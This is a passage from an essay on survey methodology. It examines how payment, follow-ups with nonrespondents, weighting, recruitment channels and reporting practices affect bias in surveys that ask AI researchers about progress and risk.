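Most organisers who want more replies start by offering money. In ESPAI's payment pilot, described earlier, people offered $50 answered substantially more often than people offered nothing. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team chose the two groups of 1,003 people at random, so the money very probably caused the difference.

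Neither that page nor Grace and colleagues give the two response rates when they describe the pilot. With about 920 working addresses in each group, a difference of three percentage points would probably have been distinguishable from chance, so "substantially" could mean any gap of three points or more.

Money can also change who answers, which matters more here than the number of replies. Someone who takes part for $50 doesn't need to care about the topic. In the bird-watching experiment described earlier, enclosing $2 weakened the link between interest and response. If sceptics about AI risk answer only when paid, the paid pilot group should have looked less worried than the unpaid one, but the pilot was too small to test this well. With response rates of 15% in one group and 10% in the other, there would have been about 138 and 92 answers, and the share of worried people would have had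 to differ by about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance.

Payment also affects who takes part. Vael Gates, who invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML to paid interviews about AI, usually got replies from fewer than 5%. Gates thinks the sample over-represented friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to help, talk about their work or earn some money. For a survey about risk, that bias is probably less harmful than an excess of people worried about AI.

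Some rewards fail to raise response rates or even lower them. *Incentivizing Responses in International Organization Elite Surveys* describes a preregistered experiment with World Bank staff, who may resemble well-paid AI researchers more than the general public does. The researchers offered some people a chance to win an Amazon voucher, some a donation to charity, and some a detailed report on the findings. None of the three raised the response rate compared with offering nothing, and the voucher draw cut it from around 8% to around 5%. A small chance of a prize may make a request look more like marketing.

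The timing of the payment matters too. ESPAI promised its $50 on completion. *Incentives to Participate in Online Research* cites research on postal surveys in which cash enclosed with the questionnaire raised response by an average of 19%, while money promised on completion typically didn't help. The evidence for online surveys is mixed. Sending $5 in advance to everyone on ESPAI's list would cost about $100,000, compared with at most $138,900 for the rewards ESPAI promised its 2,778 respondents, but most of the $5 payments would go to people who never answer.

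### A smaller sample with a higher response rate

The commenter who objected to ESPAI's 15% response rate suggested instead inviting a random sample of about 4,000 people and offering each of them much more, perhaps $100. Only people who answered would be paid, so a 30% response rate would cost about $120,000.

The survey team replied that it had tried offering $100 the year before, and that if anything this had lowered the response rate. The team's other trials that year were uncontrolled, so this may be weak evidence. However, *Do participation rates vary with participation payments in laboratory experiments* also found little variation in turnout when advertised payments ranged from $5 to $15. After follow-up studies with offers of up to $100, it concluded that small increases are unlikely to matter much. Raising the payment from $50 to $100 may not be enough to persuade people who ignored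 the $50 offer.

Suppose that a larger reward did work. A survey's total error combines its bias with the random error from having a limited number of answers:

typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

The next table applies this to an invented case. Half of the people on the list are worried about AI, and they are more likely to answer than the other half, by the selection ratio shown.

| Design | Answers | Selection ratio | Survey finds | Typical error | Cost of rewards |
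|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 invited, 15% answer for $50 | 3,000 | 1.37 | 57.8% | 7.9 points | $150,000 |
| 4,000 invited, 30% answer for $100 | 1,200 | 1.37 | 57.8% | 7.9 points | $120,000 |
| 4,000 invited, 30% answer for $100 | 1,200 | 1.15 | 53.5% | 3.8 points | $120,000 |
| 500 invited, 60% answer for $200 | 300 | 1.15 | 53.5% | 4.5 points | $60,000 |

The smaller sample is better only if the extra money narrows the gap in willingness between the two groups. If it makes everyone twice as likely to answer, as in the second row, the organisers save some money but get the same wrong result. If it does narrow the gap, 300 answers are much more accurate than 3,000. Random error is a minor problem compared with bias. Without bias, about 40 answers would be as accurate as the 3,000 in the first row.

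A very high response rate would limit the gap between the response rates of worried and unworried people. If half of the people invited are worried and 90% of everyone answers, at least 80% of the unworried half must have answered, so the worried half's response rate can be at most 1.25 times as high. At a 30% overall response rate there is no such limit, so the critic's design would still depend on the untested hope that $100 appeals most to people who otherwise wouldn't answer.

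A smaller survey would also give up some detail. ESPAI asks about 39 tasks, from folding laundry to replicating a machine learning paper, and gives each respondent four of them, which yields around 250 forecasts per task. A survey of 1,200 respondents would yield about 110. A large, cheap survey suits these questions, where organisers mainly want to compare tasks, while the disputed questions about risk are better suited to a small, expensive one.

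### Going back to people who didn't answer

Organisers can combine the two by running the large survey first and then spending heavily on a random sample of the people who didn't respond. Müller and Bostrom tried this without the spending for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They pressed 28 people who hadn't responded, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 of the most-cited authors, and got three answers. They left out the general-AI group, which already seemed biased the other way, and the Greek association, because they couldn't tell which of its members had answered.

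How reassuring the three replies are depends on whether they are compared with the mean or the median. The late respondent from the philosophy conference gave a 50% date slightly before that group's mean of 2092 but decades after its median of 2048. The median is the better comparison because a few people who named very distant years pulled the mean up. By that measure, this reply did fit the worry that sceptics had stayed away. The other two respondents, both highly cited authors, expected HLMI about 25 years before their group's median.

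A properly funded follow-up would estimate the one quantity that the main survey can't supply, the opinions of non-respondents. For ESPAI's 2023 round, with a response rate of 15% and 57.8% of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, the calculation would be:

share of everyone invited = 0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × (share among non-respondents)

If the follow-up found 48%, the corrected figure would be 49.5%, which is no longer a majority. Because non-respondents carry 85% of the weight, the result's precision depends almost entirely on the size of the follow-up. The table shows how many answers the follow-up would need, assuming that 60% of the people approached take part for $300 each.

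| Margin of error wanted | Answers needed | People approached | Cost of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 70 | 117 | $21,000 |
| ±5 points | 280 | 467 | $84,000 |
| ±3 points | 770 | 1,283 | $231,000 |

A project that already spends over $100,000 on rewards could achieve a margin of five points, but the 60% is doubtful. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports that ordinary invitations to a 49-question survey produced completion rates of 4.25% and 2.84% among authors at two leading venues, one in AI and one in human-computer interaction. At 4.25%, organisers would have to email about 6,600 people to get 280 answers, and would learn little about the other 6,300. They should therefore limit a follow-up to two or three questions and approach people individually, by phone or through a colleague if necessary.

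If 60% took part in the follow-up and half of them gave at least 5%, the true share among everyone invited could still be anywhere from 34% to 68%, depending on the views of those who still refused. That range is much narrower than the 8.7% to 93.7% that the main survey alone allows.

AI Impacts mentions that it could still pay some respondents much more than $50 and estimate the effect. The organisers would assign the larger reward at random in the first invitation. Suppose 15% of people offered $50 respond, and 57.8% of those respondents are worried, while 45% of people offered $500 respond, and 53% of those respondents are worried. If everyone who would respond for $50 would also respond for $500, then 30% of those invited would respond only for the larger sum, and 50.6% of that group would be worried. The organisers would then have direct evidence about people who ignore the usual offer,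 though not about those who refuse $500.

An easier check is to compare people who answered at once with those who needed several reminders. ESPAI sent at least four reminders. If people who needed more reminders were steadily less worried, those who never answered might well be less worried still. But finding no such trend would prove little, because people who never answered could still differ from those who answered late.

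### Weighting the answers

Weighting is the cheapest remedy because it needs no new answers. The organiser sorts respondents into groups, such as engineers and academics, and weights each person's answer by their group's known share of the population divided by its share of respondents. Answers from underrepresented groups then count for more.

In the earlier 1,000-person example, 30% of the population are engineers. Willingness to answer depends on profession in Case A and on opinion in Case B.

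| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' share of respondents | 17.6% | 27.3% |
| Weight of each engineer's answer | 1.70 | 1.10 |
| Weight of each academic's answer | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Responding engineers who hold X | 40% | 57.1% |
| Responding academics who hold X | 60% | 75% |
| Result before weighting | 56.5% | 70.1% |
| Result after weighting | 54.0% | 69.6% |
| True figure | 54.0% | 54.0% |

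In Case A, the engineers who answered are typical of all engineers, but there are too few of them, so counting each one 1.7 times corrects the result. In Case B, 57.1% of the engineers who answered hold X, compared with 40% of all engineers, and the academics who answered are skewed in the same way. Weighting corrects the proportions of engineers and academics, but the percentage for each group is still wrong.

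Weighting ESPAI's risk figure by citations would barely change it, because highly cited respondents gave similar answers to everyone else. It would work better to weight by a trait more closely related to opinions about risk, such as how much people have thought about smarter-than-human machines. ESPAI already includes this question, but organisers would also need to know how everyone invited would answer it. Public profiles don't contain that information, but organisers could get it by asking a follow-up sample one extra question.

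The larger obstacle is that nobody knows what share of the field each group makes up. Weighting respondents to match the invitation list, as the LEAP panel does, doesn't correct for people missing from that list. To weight for engineers who were never on it, organisers would have to guess how many there are. If 40% of engineers and 60% of academics hold some view, the weighted result is 54% when engineers are 30% of the field, 50% when they are half and 44% when they are 80%. An organiser who can't choose between these figures should publish all of them.

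Heavy weights also make a result less precise. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 respondents are engineers and the organiser believes that engineers make up half of the field. Each engineer's answer then counts ten times as much as it would without weighting, so half of the result depends on 50 people. The survey is only about as precise as one with 190 equally weighted answers. Recruiting more engineers is better than relying on heavy weights.

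### Recruiting engineers

Employers' staff lists include engineers who don't publish. For *AI Where It Matters* (2025), researchers emailed 8,000 Microsoft developers, chosen at random across product groups, roles and regions. They sent one reminder and offered a raffle for ten $50 gift cards. About 15% answered, the same rate as ESPAI's. The researchers removed 333 responses, mostly because they were incomplete, failed attention checks or followed a mechanical pattern, which left 860.

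The survey asked developers where they wanted AI's help in their daily work. They were probably more willing to answer that than a questionnaire about the year 2047, though the researchers didn't test this. The raffle may also have encouraged responses, or, judging by the World Bank experiment, it may have had no effect.

ESPAI could adapt this approach by matching questions to respondents' jobs. It already asks each respondent about four randomly chosen tasks, so it could instead ask people who build payment systems about the payment-processing website, and people who work in security about finding and patching flaws. It would also have to ask everyone a few identical questions, on HLMI and extremely bad outcomes, so that organisers could tell whether groups disagreed or had just been asked different questions.

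Recruiting through employers creates its own selection bias, because a company has to agree first and can refuse if it expects embarrassing answers about the dangers of its products. Staff may also worry that their managers will see their answers, which matters much more for a question about extinction than for one about coding tools. An outside organisation that collects the answers and reports only totals across several companies would reduce both problems.

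Survey designers can also recruit by job title. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) used a University of Michigan mailing list of 18,851 employees with "research" in their titles, along with newsletters and online groups that included a professional association for research software engineers. Research software engineers build software at universities, and sector comparisons count them as academics. But many people with "research" in their titles have never written a program, and a search for "engineer" would include civil engineers. Organisers need an opening question about what people do at work, and should record how many people it screens out.

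With a quota, organisers keep inviting people until, say, 300 engineers have responded. This guarantees enough engineers to analyse separately, but the quota fills up with those who are easiest to reach and quickest to reply. If engineers who worry about AI are keener to answer, a full quota will contain too many of them, as in Case B.

Each recruitment channel distorts the sample differently, so survey designers can learn more by using two or three than by perfecting one. If engineers recruited through employers, a professional association and LinkedIn gave similar answers to the same question, it would be hard to attribute the result to any single channel. If their answers differed widely, the designers would at least know how much the choice of channel matters.

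### What to publish

Good reporting lets readers judge how much bias there could be, though it can't remove it. *Success in Science* (2026), which draws on a survey of scientists in Poland, gives a response rate of 20.97%. That figure is generous because it counts everyone who opened the questionnaire, 13,694 of the 65,300 people invited. Only 11,315 (17.3%) answered it in full, and the analysis uses 10,788 (16.5%). The paper prints all these counts, so readers can work out the lower rates themselves.

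When organisers can't know how many people saw an invitation, they should report the number of responses and exclusions instead of a response rate, because these counts are more useful than a percentage with an invented denominator. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how developers review code written by AI, recruited participants through email and LinkedIn. It reports that 261 people responded, and that 239 remained after excluding one who had not consented and 21 who had left most questions blank.

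The following checklist covers the information that matters most for surveys of AI experts.

| Item | What authors should publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| List | The sources of names, the dates covered and the groups left out | Check whether the headline describes the people invited or a wider population |
| Response rate | Counts of people emailed, bounced, started, finished and analysed | Recalculate the rate in the same way for every survey they compare |
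| Job roles | The share of respondents who mainly do research, build systems, manage or make policy | See whether "industry" includes any engineers |
| Invitation | The full text, subject line, sender, reward and reminders | Judge who would find the request attractive or annoying |
| Non-respondents | A comparison with a random sample of people who didn't answer, including opinions if possible | Look for missing groups, remembering that matching profiles don't prove matching opinions |
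| Bounds | The lowest and highest possible results, and the selection ratio that would overturn the main claim | Decide whether that ratio is plausible |

Readers can calculate the last row themselves. If a share s of respondents hold a view and the response rate is R, the share among everyone invited is between R × s and R × s + (1 − R). The selection ratio is how many times as likely people who hold the view are to answer as people who don't. A ratio of s / (1 − s) would overturn a majority result. That ratio is 1.08 for a result of 52% and 4 for a result of 80%.

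ESPAI's 2023 paper does most of the things on this list. Grace and colleagues describe how they compiled the list of people to invite, count the people lost at each stage, print a typical invitation and compare respondents with non-respondents. They group people by employer but not by job role, and they don't calculate how much selection it would take to change their main results. It would also help to see the response rates and answers about risk for both groups in the payment pilot.
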